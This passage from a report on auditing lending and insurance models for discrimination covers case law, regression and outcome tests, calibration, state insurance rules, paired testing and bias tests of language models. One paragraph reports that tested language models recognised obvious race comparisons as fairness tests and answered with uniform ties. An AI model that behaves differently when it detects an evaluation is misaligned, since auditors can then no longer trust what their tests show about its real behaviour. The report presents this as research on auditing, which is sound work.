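| Local residents | 17% of borrowers Black, 30% of residents Black | 23 |
| National population | 17% of borrowers Black, about 13% of the country Black | No shortfall |

The same decisions can show a modest disparity, an enormous one or none, depending on who is counted. Comparing applicants isolates the model's decisions best, but leaves out people whom the lender discouraged from applying. Comparing residents includes them, but also includes many people who never wanted a loan. Counting only qualified applicants makes sense if the lender's minimum income requirement is not in dispute. If the challenger says the requirement is discriminatory, leaving out everyone who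 fails it removes part of the harm from the calculation.

The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), an employment case from the suburbs of St. Louis. Over two school years the district hired 405 teachers, of whom 15, or 3.7 percent, were Black. The trial court had found no discrimination because the district also had few Black pupils. The Supreme Court held that the right comparison was with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market, but the parties disagreed about whether that market included the city. Black teachers made up 15.4 percent of teachers in the city and county of St. Louis combined, and 5.7 percent in the county alone. The jury formula gives a shortfall of about 6.5 standard deviations with the city included and 1.7 without it. The district wanted to exclude the city because the city's schools aimed for a teaching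 staff that was half Black. The Court sent the question back to the trial court and added that data on actual applicants, if available, would be "very relevant".

In *Castaneda*, the choice of population made no practical difference. Texas suggested that differences in education explained the shortfall of Mexican Americans on the jury lists. When the Court counted only people aged 25 and over with some schooling, the Mexican American share of the population fell from 79 to 65 percent, but the shortfall was still about 16 standard deviations. An auditor can likewise calculate the disparity for each plausible population, since a finding that holds for all of them is much harder to dispute.

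Landlords rarely record applicants' race, so tenant-screening cases often depend on broader statistics. In the CoreLogic case, the court listed three situations in which state or national figures can stand in for applicants:

- There is no reason to think the local population differs in the relevant respect.
- The challenged rule itself discourages people from applying.
- Reliable data on applicants do not exist.

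The court added that defendants cannot avoid liability by failing to record race. It also distinguished housing from employment, where many jobs require qualifications that the general population lacks. Eligibility to rent depends largely on income and location, and the challengers had evidence that Black and Latino people faced higher rates of arrest and incarceration at every income level.

Even so, the court left the point for trial. CoreLogic argued that statewide figures might not describe people who apply for subsidised housing in cities, and the court thought a factfinder could reasonably agree with either side. Broad statistics may be enough to get a case to trial, but records of the applicants a model scored would be stronger evidence.

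### What changes with a learned model

These tests came from cases about human decisions, including *Castaneda* and *Hazelwood*, where ruling out chance was a step towards inferring that officials had discriminated on purpose. A fixed model usually gives identical applications the same result, so chance affects the disparity mainly through who happens to apply. A gap of 10 standard deviations means that the disparity would very probably reappear with similar applicants next year, but it is not evidence of anyone's intent.

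Very large samples make the test too easy to fail. If a national lender approves 71.75 percent of 200,000 Black applicants and 72 percent of 800,000 white applicants, the gap is 2.2 standard deviations, although the adverse impact ratio is 0.997. In samples this large, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the parties instead dispute whether it is practically significant, for which the law provides no formula.

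**A movable cut-off** changes every measure based on approvals. The table uses the same bell curves as before, with the standardised mean difference fixed at 0.33:

| Cut-off | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Adverse impact ratio | Denial ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | 94.3% | 89.4% | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 75 | 71.9% | 59.9% | 0.83 | 1.4 |
| 80 | 53.2% | 40.1% | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 85 | 33.7% | 22.7% | 0.67 | 1.2 |

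Raising the cut-off from 75 to 80 makes the lender fail the four-fifths rule without any change to the model. The denial ratio, however, seems to improve. A fair audit therefore has to test the cut-off the lender uses, and preferably those it might adopt when credit tightens. The standardised mean difference is stable across cut-offs, but it can hide a disparity concentrated at one end of the scale, where the lender may make its decisions.

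Clients of a screening company may also configure its product differently. More than 120 properties in Connecticut used CoreLogic's product, which let landlords choose the categories of crime that would disqualify an applicant and how far back to search, up to 99 years for convictions and 7 years for other charges. An average across clients could hide large differences between them. If two landlords with identical pools of applicants used cut-offs of 65 and 85 in the table, their combined adverse impact ratio would be 0.88, but the stricter landlord's would be 0.67. The vendor needs to report results for each client's settings, and clients need to know that the vendor's overall figure may not apply to their buildings.

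If the small branch retrains its model every 200 applications, each version will make too few decisions for a reliable test. Combining the versions gives a larger sample, but a harmful version can go unnoticed in the average. The company can avoid much of this problem by running each new version on the same large file of past applications before using it. This allows a precise comparison between versions, though future applicants may differ from past ones.

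**Small and intersecting groups** are the hardest to test. Suppose half of the applicants in each racial group in the original file are women, and the lender approves 66 percent of Black men, 54 percent of Black women and 72 percent of white applicants of either sex. The overall adverse impact ratio is 0.83 for Black applicants and 0.97 for women. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule, but the approval rate for Black women is only 0.75 times that of white men.

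Testing every combination of demographic groups raises the number of false alarms. An engineer interviewed by Black and colleagues described working across a "2 by 7 matrix" of groups. If an auditor compared one of those 14 groups with each of the other 13, using independent tests at a 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 49 percent. A stricter level would reduce that risk but make real disparities in small groups harder to detect. Reducing one group's disparity can increase another's, which practitioners call the "train-crash" problem.

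### How lenders test in practice

The best available account of how lenders use these measures comes from 35 interviews that Black and colleagues conducted with engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. Everyone they interviewed at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending unit. Many firms first rate each model by risk, then give the deepest review to models that directly affect consumers, especially those used to approve or price loans.

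In a typical review, staff first consider whether each input has an understandable connection to creditworthiness and how strongly it correlates with a protected trait. Some firms keep green, yellow and red lists of permitted, questionable and forbidden inputs. For the riskiest models, staff then calculate adverse impact ratios, standardised mean differences and marginal effects, and consider whether the disparities are statistically and practically significant.

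Firms differ widely on what counts as too large a disparity. Regulators have never prescribed a metric or a threshold, and one engineer said any reasonable method was acceptable. One lawyer's institution compared the default rates a model predicted for each group with the group's past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the existing gap. That check can detect exaggerated predictions, but it does not measure who gets approved, so a model could pass with a very low adverse impact ratio. Another lawyer's firm often did not test models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it did not know what it would change.

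How lenders divide the work can also make testing less useful. Many lenders keep demographic data from developers to avoid any suggestion that race influenced a model's design. Some also withhold the test results. One engineer described developers being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another institution gave developers an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could run it, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could work out the hidden demographic information.

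The interviews did not cover smaller institutions or state regulators, and people in compliance jobs have reasons to describe their employers favourably, so practice elsewhere may be weaker. Participants said regular examinations by regulators drove their testing more than the threat of lawsuits did. The CFPB has since said in a memo that it will not pursue bias assessments "based solely on statistical evidence", which Black and colleagues regard as essentially ending its review of potential disparate impact. This removes lenders' main reason for running the tests, though they can still run them.

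## Separating group differences in risk from discrimination

The lender in the earlier example approved 72 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants. It may argue that differences in the two groups' finances explain the gap. An auditor can test that claim by comparing applicants with similar finances, or by looking at how the loans turned out. Comparing similar applicants works fairly well when people make the decisions, but it can fail completely for a model that does not use race as an input, so auditors of models increasingly rely on outcomes.

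### How a regression divides the gap

Suppose the lender's file also records whether each applicant has a strong or a weak credit history:

| Credit history | White applicants | White approval rate | Black applicants | Black approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 6,400 | 80% | 1,200 | 76% |
| Weak | 1,600 | 40% | 800 | 36% |
| All | 8,000 | 72% | 2,000 | 60% |

Black applicants more often have a weak history. If the lender had approved them at the white rate within each row, it would have approved 64 percent. Credit history therefore accounts for 8 points of the 12-point gap, and 4 points remain. A regression makes the same comparison for many factors at once. For this file it gives

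approval rate = 80% − 40 points if credit history is weak − 4 points if Black

Credit history is a *control*. The last number is the race coefficient, which is the difference in approval between Black and white applicants who are alike on every control.

The remaining 4 points may not be discrimination. If the lender also considered savings, and Black applicants with the same credit history had less saved, a regression that omits savings would again have omitted variable bias, and its race coefficient would include the effect of savings.

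### What courts and examiners accept

Defendants can nearly always name a factor that a regression left out. The leading U.S. Supreme Court decision on that objection is *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a pay case against North Carolina's Agricultural Extension Service. The service had run separate Black and white branches until 1965 and had paid its Black staff less. The challengers compared employees with the same job title, education and tenure, and found that Black employees earned $331 less a year in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. The appeals court rejected the analysis because it did not include "all measurable variables thought to have an effect on salary level", such as pay rises that varied by county.

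The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice William Brennan, whose reasoning the whole Court adopted, wrote that leaving out variables normally affects how persuasive a regression is, not whether a court may consider it, although some regressions may be too incomplete to be relevant at all. A challenger has to show only that discrimination is more likely than not.

Brennan also showed how to test the objection that a control is missing. County differences could explain the racial gap only if Black employees were concentrated in the counties that contributed least to salaries, and the government had evidence that they were not. Adding a control can also widen a gap. The employer's expert found a racial salary gap of $384 for 1975, which rose to $475 when he added performance rankings, although the second analysis was missing a fifth of the data.

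Under the Second Circuit's *Sobel v. Yeshiva Univ.* (1988), a defendant who attacks a regression for omitting factors must show that including them would weaken the disparity. A lender should find this easier than most defendants, because it holds the data.

Regression suits disparate treatment claims best because it isolates the influence of the trait itself. The Federal Judicial Center's guide for judges quotes an appeals court that described this as the typical use of regression in sex discrimination cases. In a disparate impact case, controls can remove the harm at issue from the measured gap. If the challenger objects to the lender's use of credit history, the relevant gap is the full 12 points, not the 4 that remain after controls, and the lender has to justify the other 8.

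Bank examiners also use regression. An earlier handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described it as a tool for selected examinations. According to RATA Associates' *What Regression Analysis Can and Cannot Prove in Fair Lending*, a vendor's guide, the current handbook refers to "statistical modeling", and the agencies' joint procedures list statistical analysis alongside comparisons of individual loan files.

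Statistics alone do not determine the outcome of a redlining examination. GAO reviewed three examinations in which OCC examiners rejected the banks' objections to the statistics and concluded that the banks had potentially redlined. In two others, examiners considered the objections, ran further analyses and cleared the banks.

### The Boston Fed study

The most disputed regression in this field came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Public mortgage records showed large racial gaps in denials but lacked credit histories, so the bank's economists asked Boston lenders for 38 more pieces of information about applications made in 1990. Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996) reported in *Mortgage Lending in Boston* that lenders had denied 28 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10 percent of white applicants. Controlling for finances, credit history and the property reduced the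 gap from 18 points to about 8. Lenders would have denied about 20 percent of white applicants with the same recorded characteristics as the minority applicants.

Critics attacked the study on three main grounds:

- **Errors in the data.** Some records contained implausible figures, and critics argued that a small number of bad records could produce the result.
- **A missing control.** Lenders had also reported whether each applicant's credit history met their guidelines. Day and Liebowitz (1998), in *Mortgage Lending to Minorities*, argued that the evidence of discrimination disappeared once they removed doubtful records and controlled for this answer.
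- **The wrong test.** The economist Gary Becker argued in a 1993 magazine column that the evidence did not prove bias, because a study of discrimination should examine how profitable the loans were.

In *The Color of Credit*, Ross and Yinger (2002) re-examined the data and found that correcting the errors did not remove the racial gap. They also objected to controlling for whether applicants met the lender's guidelines, because lenders had supplied this information after deciding on the application. A lender that had turned someone down had a reason to record that the person fell short. But they accepted that part of the gap might reflect differences in standards between lenders rather than unequal treatment by any one lender.

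The replies to criticisms of the study's data errors and controls seem stronger than the criticisms. The study is good evidence that similar applicants fared differently in Boston in 1990, but weaker evidence of what caused the difference.

### Controls that carry discrimination

The guidelines answer is what economists call a *bad control*, a control variable that the discrimination under study may have affected. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants have identical finances. Staff mark 80 of the white applicants and 60 of the Black applicants as meeting the guidelines, and the lender approves exactly those applicants. The 20-point gap in approval rates is entirely due to biased marking. But a regression that controls for the mark gives a race coefficient of zero, because the lender treats everyone with the same mark alike.

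An audit can wrongly find bias if it leaves out a legitimate control, or miss real bias if it includes a bad one. One way to judge a control is by who produced it. A grade from the lender's staff can contain the lender's own bias, while a credit score from an outside bureau cannot, though it may reflect discrimination elsewhere. If it is unclear whether a control belongs in the model, an auditor can report the race coefficient with and without it, as the parties in the Boston dispute did between them.

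### Why a race-blind model always passes

The lender with two ZIP codes predicted a default risk of 18 percent for everyone in ZIP 1 and 12 percent for everyone in ZIP 2. Without controls, the average prediction is 3.6 percentage points higher for group A than for group B. If the auditor controls for ZIP code, she compares A and B applicants in the same ZIP, who have identical predictions, so the group coefficient is zero. It would still be zero if the lender rejected everyone in ZIP 1.

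The same is true of any model that does not use group as an input. If f is the model's formula, then

average score given inputs and group = f(inputs) = average score given inputs

If an auditor controls for every input to the model, in enough detail to match its formula, group membership will explain none of the remaining variation in the model's outputs. Coots and colleagues make this point about lending audits, where adjusting for the full set of risk variables would correctly show no direct effect of race. But the auditor could have learned the same thing from a list of the model's inputs, and the result gives no information about proxies.

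If an auditor controls for only some of the inputs, the race coefficient depends on which ones are left out, and an online lender may use thousands. Applying a simple regression to a complicated model can also produce a false alarm. If risk rises steeply at very high debt levels and the regression assumes a straight line, the race coefficient may include some of the effect of debt.

Regression is still useful for testing the human decisions made around a model. Suppose staff override rejections more often for white applicants than for other applicants with the same scores. A regression of final decisions on score and race would reveal this.

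### Two studies of mortgage lending

Another way to deal with missing risk controls is to study loans on which the lender carries almost no credit risk. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee the mortgages they buy against default, and set their fees from a schedule based mainly on credit score and loan size relative to the home's value. Loans in the same cell of the schedule carry the same fee, so credit risk should not explain a difference in their interest rates.

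Within those cells, Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates, at an estimated cost of more than $450 million a year across the loans studied. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, describe the disparity among algorithmic lenders as smaller but still material. It was smaller mainly for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. For loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, algorithmic lenders had gaps similar to other lenders'.

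An interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price, because borrowers can pay upfront for a lower rate by buying discount points. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) found that differences in points offset the racial gaps in rates in their data. An audit of a pricing model therefore needs to examine the full price.

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on US mortgages with traditional and machine-learning models, then simulated the interest rates that would result from each. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the machine-learning model, and it widened the gaps in rates between and within groups.

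The learned model could have widened the gaps by inferring race from combinations of inputs or by fitting the relationship between finances and default more closely. Aldridge and Krawciw note that the second effect accounted for most of the change. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a proxy.

### Outcome tests and the problem of averages

Becker's proposal follows from his 1950s work on discrimination. A lender prejudiced against a group would lend to its members only when the expected profit was unusually high, so the lender's loans to that group should be more profitable than its other loans. The test needs no list of controls because an auditor looks at what borrowers repaid rather than why the lender approved them.

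Default rates are the easiest outcome to compare, but they can mislead. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's risk exactly and wants to lend to anyone with a risk below 10 percent. Each group has 100 applicants:

| Risk of default | Group A applicants | Group B applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 50 | 15 |
| 6% | 30 | 35 |
| 9% | 20 | 50 |

If the lender follows its rule for both groups, it approves everyone. Group A defaults at an average rate of 4.6 percent and group B at 6.9 percent. An auditor might conclude that the lender was more lenient with B, although it applied the same limit to both groups.

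Now suppose the lender discriminates by refusing B applicants with a risk of 9 percent while still accepting A applicants with the same risk. Half of group B loses access to credit. The B borrowers who remain default at 4.8 percent, almost the same rate as group A, so comparing default rates makes the discriminatory lender look fair.

Prejudice changes decisions at the margin, for the riskiest applicants the lender will still accept, but a default rate averages over everyone it accepted. Economists call this problem *inframarginality*. It was the main reply to critics who cited default rates against the Boston study. It also weakened the defence for predictive models in HUD's 2020 rule, because the discriminatory lender in this example would have qualified for that defence on a crude comparison of default rates.

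Profits are a better measure when the lender sets an individual price for each borrower. A lender that estimates risk correctly and charges more for higher risk should expect about the same return on every loan, so average returns should be similar even for groups with very different risks. This reasoning depends on lenders competing with each other and being indifferent to risk. A lender that dislikes risk will demand a higher return from riskier borrowers, so average returns may differ between groups without discrimination.

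### Calibration by group

An auditor can also check calibration within each group by comparing default rates across groups among borrowers with the same score. This largely avoids inframarginality, because the comparison doesn't depend on how many borrowers in each group have high scores. If a lender withholds its scores but its interest rates rise steadily with predicted risk, an outside auditor can compare default rates at each interest rate instead.

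A model can pass a calibration test and still be unfair. Suppose half of a group's members have a 2 percent risk of default and the other half have a 10 percent risk. A lender ignores the data that distinguish the two halves, assigns everyone in the group the average risk of 6 percent, and rejects all applicants above 5 percent. Its predictions are calibrated for the group, but it has rejected the low-risk half. An outcome test would not detect this either, because the lender made no loans to the group. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the lender ignored information that would have separated low-risk applicants from high-risk ones.

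### The audit of 79,251 personal loans

Coots and colleagues applied Becker's test to an online platform that automatically approves and prices unsecured personal loans. Their main file covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and included monthly repayment records and every risk variable the platform used. The platform had inferred race with BISG and gender from first names.

For each group, they pooled the payments and calculated the annualised internal rate of return, which is the yearly rate of profit implied by what the platform lent, what borrowers repaid and when.

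| Borrowers | Annual return |
| --- | --- |
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

By Becker's logic, the platform charged Black borrowers and men too little for their risk compared with other borrowers, and charged women too much. The test measures price relative to risk, so it doesn't show whether Black borrowers paid higher rates in absolute terms.

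Coots and colleagues examined other explanations for the gaps. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but that should have made loans to Black borrowers and men more profitable, because both groups were among those with the highest target returns and the largest losses. To test whether these borrowers were better at rejecting bad offers, the researchers estimated the returns if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested, and found the same pattern.

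The platform might also have charged higher prices to people willing to pay them, which would explain the gap but not excuse it. Courts have held that "market forces" do not justify disparities in loan terms, and Coots and colleagues expect the same principle to apply to algorithmic pricing.

The evidence points instead to the miscalibration described earlier, which understated risk for Black borrowers and overstated it for women. The platform would not disclose its risk score, so Coots and colleagues based this finding on a model they built from the same inputs. They checked the finding against the platform's actual prices and found that, at the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

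Ordinary accuracy checks would probably have missed the problem. A common measure is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Adding race and gender corrected the model's errors for each group but raised that chance only from 66.5 to 66.7 percent.

The correction would also have lowered approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and raised them by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would have risen by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. A lender cannot lawfully make that correction, so if a regulator insisted on equal returns, the lender would have to find race-neutral information that captures the same differences in risk. Coots and colleagues do not know what that information would be.

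The study covers only funded loans, so it cannot show whether the platform wrongly rejected people. A lender could turn away Black applicants at random, price the remaining loans fairly and still pass the test. Race and gender were also inferred from names and addresses. The results held when each borrower received a single label instead of probabilities, but that check relied on the same names and addresses. Coots and colleagues think inferring race may have made the gaps look smaller than they were.

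The results also may not apply to housing. These were unsecured loans from one company, while a mortgage lender can recover money from the home and often sells the loan. Three-year loans from 2019 also ran through the pandemic, when relief payments and job losses may have affected groups differently. Outsiders could use the same method on mortgages, but they would need the lender's data or a regulator's help because public mortgage records do not include repayments.

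### Colorado's draft test for insurers

Insurance regulators have come closer than lending regulators to writing such tests down. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside data or models in ways that unfairly discriminate. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* (2023) set out a regression audit in stages to apply the law to life insurance.

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race with BIFSG.
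2. It regresses approval on race. It may control only for policy type, the amount insured, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. If a group's approval rate differs from the white rate at the 5 percent significance level, and by at least 5 percentage points, the insurer must examine its inputs.
4. A parallel test covers premiums. The trigger is a significant difference together with a premium rate at least 5 percent above the average for all policies.
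5. To examine the inputs, the insurer fits two regressions of its decisions on all of them, one with race and one without. If the weight on any outside data source changes, the draft deems that source unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must correct the problem.

The short list of controls affects which insurers must continue to the input test. In the lender's file at the start of this section, the gap is 12 points without a control for credit history and 4 points with it. A life insurer with the same figures would have to continue to the input test, because the draft counts credit history as outside data and does not allow it as a control. This prevents an insurer from using the data under suspicion to explain away a disparity. But the draft does not allow medical history as a control either, so some insurers would reach the input test because of real differences in health.

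The input test has a more serious flaw, which is that a pure proxy would pass it. The test resembles the Federal Reserve's check for a differential effect, in which the weight on ZIP code fell once the model controlled for race. But the Federal Reserve was predicting what borrowers did, while Colorado's draft would have insurers predict their own decisions. If the two-ZIP lender regressed its predicted risks on ZIP code, the weight on ZIP 1 would be 6 points. Adding group would leave it at 6, because group has no separate effect on a race-blind formula. Refitting the model to actual defaults would reduce the weight to zero and reveal the proxy.

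The test could also flag harmless inputs, because the draft allows no margin for small changes in a weight, which are likely when a simple regression approximates a complicated model. An insurer with a learned model could therefore fail without using a proxy, even though one that uses a proxy in a simple pricing formula could pass.

Insurers objected that the draft was too prescriptive. In 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers, an industry group, proposed a version that allowed more choice of control variables and of methods for inferring race. Xin and colleagues point out that this version would also control for the model's own output, so it would look only for disparities between people who received the same output. Such a test would find almost no disparities in a fully automated, race-blind model.

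Colorado has not adopted either version. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing their tests in the annual reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, because no testing rule existed. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the state reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. The exemption now covers life, car and health insurers and lasts until the state adopts testing rules. These insurers must still follow Colorado's governance and risk management rule, which does not cover home insurance.

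### New York's circular

New York chose broader instructions, and its circular covers home insurers. The state's Department of Financial Services adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on 11 July 2024 for all insurers authorised to write policies there. It applies to outside data and AI in underwriting and pricing. As Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024), in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*, describe it, an insurer should follow a process much like the three steps of a disparate impact case, but carry out every step itself:

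- Check whether the system disproportionately harms members of a protected class compared with similarly situated customers. If not, the assessment can end.
- If it does, look for a legitimate and lawful reason. Without one, change the system and test again.
- If there is a reason, search for a less discriminatory alternative and document the search. If none exists, repeat the search at least once a year.

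Insurers should test a system before they use it, regularly afterwards and after any material change. They may not rely solely on a vendor's assurance that a product complies. The department softened its position on proxies in the final text. Mayer Brown (2024) reports that the draft would have required insurers to demonstrate that outside data did not serve as a proxy for unlawful discrimination. In the final version, the department asks insurers to evaluate how far the data correlate with a protected class and, if they do, whether a legitimate business need requires their use.

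The circular suggests six kinds of measurement. Four are familiar from lending: the adverse impact ratio, standardised mean differences, significance tests and marginal effects. Another is the odds ratio for denials. For the lender that denied 40 percent of Black applicants and 28 percent of white applicants, it is

(0.40 / 0.60) / (0.28 / 0.72) = 1.71

This is higher than the denial ratio of 1.43 for the same decisions, so an auditor has to state which one a report uses. The last suggestion is to identify the variables that drive a disparity.

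New York sets no threshold for any of these measures. An insurer can adapt its tests to the product, but it also decides which customers count as similarly situated. If it defines them as people with the same values for all the model's inputs, a race-blind model will show no disparity. An examiner reviewing the insurer's records would need to check that definition before looking at the results.

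## Paired tests of people and of models

In a paired test, an investigator presents two applicants, real or simulated, who differ only in a protected trait or a signal of it. Regressions and outcome tests instead rely on decisions that a lender has already made about applicants who differ in many ways. Fair housing groups have long used paired tests on landlords and estate agents, and researchers now use them on language models such as GPT and Claude.

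### Testing landlords and agents

HUD has sponsored national paired-testing studies about once a decade since 1977. The fourth, *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013), included more than 8,000 tests of recently advertised homes sampled in 28 metropolitan areas. In each test, a white tester and a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester, matched on sex and age, separately asked about the same home. Both claimed finances that clearly qualified them for it. Each tester independently recorded whether the agent agreed to meet, how many homes the agent mentioned and how many the agent showed.

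Some differences in treatment are random. For example, an apartment may go to someone else between the two visits. Suppose agents favour the white tester in 30 of 100 tests, the minority tester in 20 and neither in 50. The *gross* measure of discrimination is 30 percent, and the *net* measure is 30 − 20 = 10 percent. Turner and colleagues rely mainly on the net measure because the gross one includes many random differences. They regard the net measure as a lower bound, since it may also subtract cases in which agents deliberately favoured minority testers.

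McNemar's test, which auditors of models also use, checks whether chance could explain the net difference. It ignores the pairs with equal treatment:

(30 − 20) / √(30 + 20) = 1.4 standard deviations

With ten times as many tests and the same proportions, the result would be 4.5.

The 2012 study found these differences from equally qualified white testers:

| Testers | Homes the agent mentioned | Homes the agent showed |
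| --- | --- | --- |
| Black renters | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer |
| Hispanic renters | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer |
| Asian renters | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer |
| Black buyers | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Asian buyers | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |
| Hispanic buyers | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In 1977, agents frequently told Black testers that an advertised home was unavailable when it was available to white testers. By 2012 this was much rarer, and the remaining discrimination was harder for any one person to notice. In one test, an agent showed a white renter two apartments and two hours later told a Hispanic renter that nothing was available.

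The results probably understate discrimination, because the testers were well qualified and other research suggests that marginal applicants face more of it. The tests also stopped before anyone submitted an application, so they did not cover tenant screening or mortgage underwriting.

### Why a tester can sue

In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a Black tester alleged that the owner of an apartment complex near Richmond, Virginia, had told her nothing was available while telling a white tester about vacancies. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a tester in her position could sue, even if she never intended to rent and expected to be lied to, because the Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing. The white tester could not sue on this ground because he had been told the truth. The Court also allowed the fair housing group that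 employed them to sue over the drain on its resources, though a 2024 decision has made such suits harder.

*Havens* settled who may sue but did not settle how much a test proves. Paired tests are useful evidence of disparate treatment because they provide a similar person of another race whom the agent treated better. But a simulated applicant is not a person, so someone who tests a model with invented applications would probably still need a real applicant or a human tester to bring this kind of claim.

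### Differences the researchers did not match

The best-known objection to paired testing comes from the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman, who criticised employment tests in 1993. Testers who match on paper may still differ in traits that an employer or landlord notices. If these traits are worse on average in one group, the test will overstate discrimination against that group. Heckman and Siegelman showed that the test can also give misleading results when the averages are equal but one group varies more.

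Suppose a landlord adds a rating for an applicant's manner to a rating for finances and accepts anyone with a total of at least 70. The manner ratings follow a bell curve with an average of zero in both groups, but the standard deviation is 10 among white testers and 5 among Black testers. The result then depends on the finances that the researchers assign:

| Finance rating of both testers | White testers accepted | Black testers accepted |
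| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 16% | 2% |
| 80 | 84% | 98% |

The landlord applies one rule to everyone, but appears to discriminate against Black testers in the first row and white testers in the second.

The objection is weaker against the HUD study, whose main outcomes were numbers of homes rather than a single acceptance or rejection. Turner and colleagues also had coders judge each tester's race from their name, voice and photograph. Agents showed fewer rental homes to minority testers whom the coders identified as minorities than to those who seemed white. This suggests that agents were responding to perceived race, though accent or manner could explain part of the difference.

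### Choosing what to change in a model's input

Apart from any randomness, a model's output depends only on its input, so an auditor can rerun an application with one change and attribute any difference in the output to that change. Unmatched traits are therefore much less of a problem than in tests of people. The choice of applicant still matters, because a small change can reverse a decision only when the application is near the cut-off.

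Deciding what to change is the harder problem. If the model has no race field, auditors have nothing to edit, and the model automatically passes a test of "the same applicant with a different race". Auditors therefore change a signal of race, such as a name, dialect, neighbourhood or school, but each of these can convey other things too. Names also suggest social class, dialect affects how formal a text sounds, and a school may indicate the quality of someone's education.

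Addresses are especially difficult to test in pairs. In the two-ZIP flood example, a paired test would show that moving an applicant to ZIP 1 adds 10 points to the predicted risk, but not that only four of those points come from floods. Comparing ZIP codes with the same flood risk would help if the auditor knew that floods mattered.

A name is a cleaner signal because it has no legitimate bearing on repayment. But conventional scoring models don't normally use names, so name tests are mainly useful for language models that read the whole application.

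### Names and dialect in tests of language models

An early experiment, reported in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024), compared models' judgements of people who wrote in African American English and in Standard American English. The models judged the first group more harshly. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) notes that their judgements were more favourable when the prompt stated race openly. Training a model to avoid open prejudice may therefore leave its response to indirect signals of race largely unchanged.

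*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an early name test in which the advice was least favourable for names associated with Black women across 42 prompt templates.

Vohra and Ravikiran found much smaller demographic effects in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They took 12 invented profiles each for hiring, consumer lending and medical triage, and varied only the name. Across 40,726 requests, the models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Being first on the list improved an applicant's rank about as much as the largest demographic effect did.

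The ranking results also showed that a model can recognise an audit. The models always gave equal ranks to four applications that were identical except for names signalling different races. They also ranked the applications equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties did not show that the models were ignoring race in particular. When asked an open question about the request's purpose, the models identified the obvious race comparisons as tests of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time.

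Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the racial comparison among applicants of different quality. The models then stopped giving ties but still showed no significant racial difference. This is fairly good evidence against large name effects in these models, but the lending rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study found in charitable aid decisions.

A name test can also fail because the model does not associate the name with a race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified users with typically Black names as Black only 9 to 36 percent of the time, depending on the list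 of names, compared with 99 percent for users explicitly labeled as Black.

The choice of signal for race often changed the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals produced statistically distinguishable gaps in opposite directions. An auditor who uses only names could therefore clear a model that responds to dialect, or report a bias that disappears with another signal. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic signals and reporting each result separately.

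### Mortgage applications

The first language-model tests of mortgage underwriting stated the applicant's race outright. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bowen and colleagues (2024) built 6,000 applications from 1,000 real records, varied race and credit score, and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants for the same approval rate. Telling the model to avoid bias eliminated the approval gap.

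Agarwal and colleagues changed the neighbourhood instead. They took 8,373 applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They matched each one to a mostly white census tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The two versions of an application differed only in the tract's relative income and minority population share. Matching on income made this a good test of the effect of racial composition, since the prompt contained no other information about the neighbourhood.

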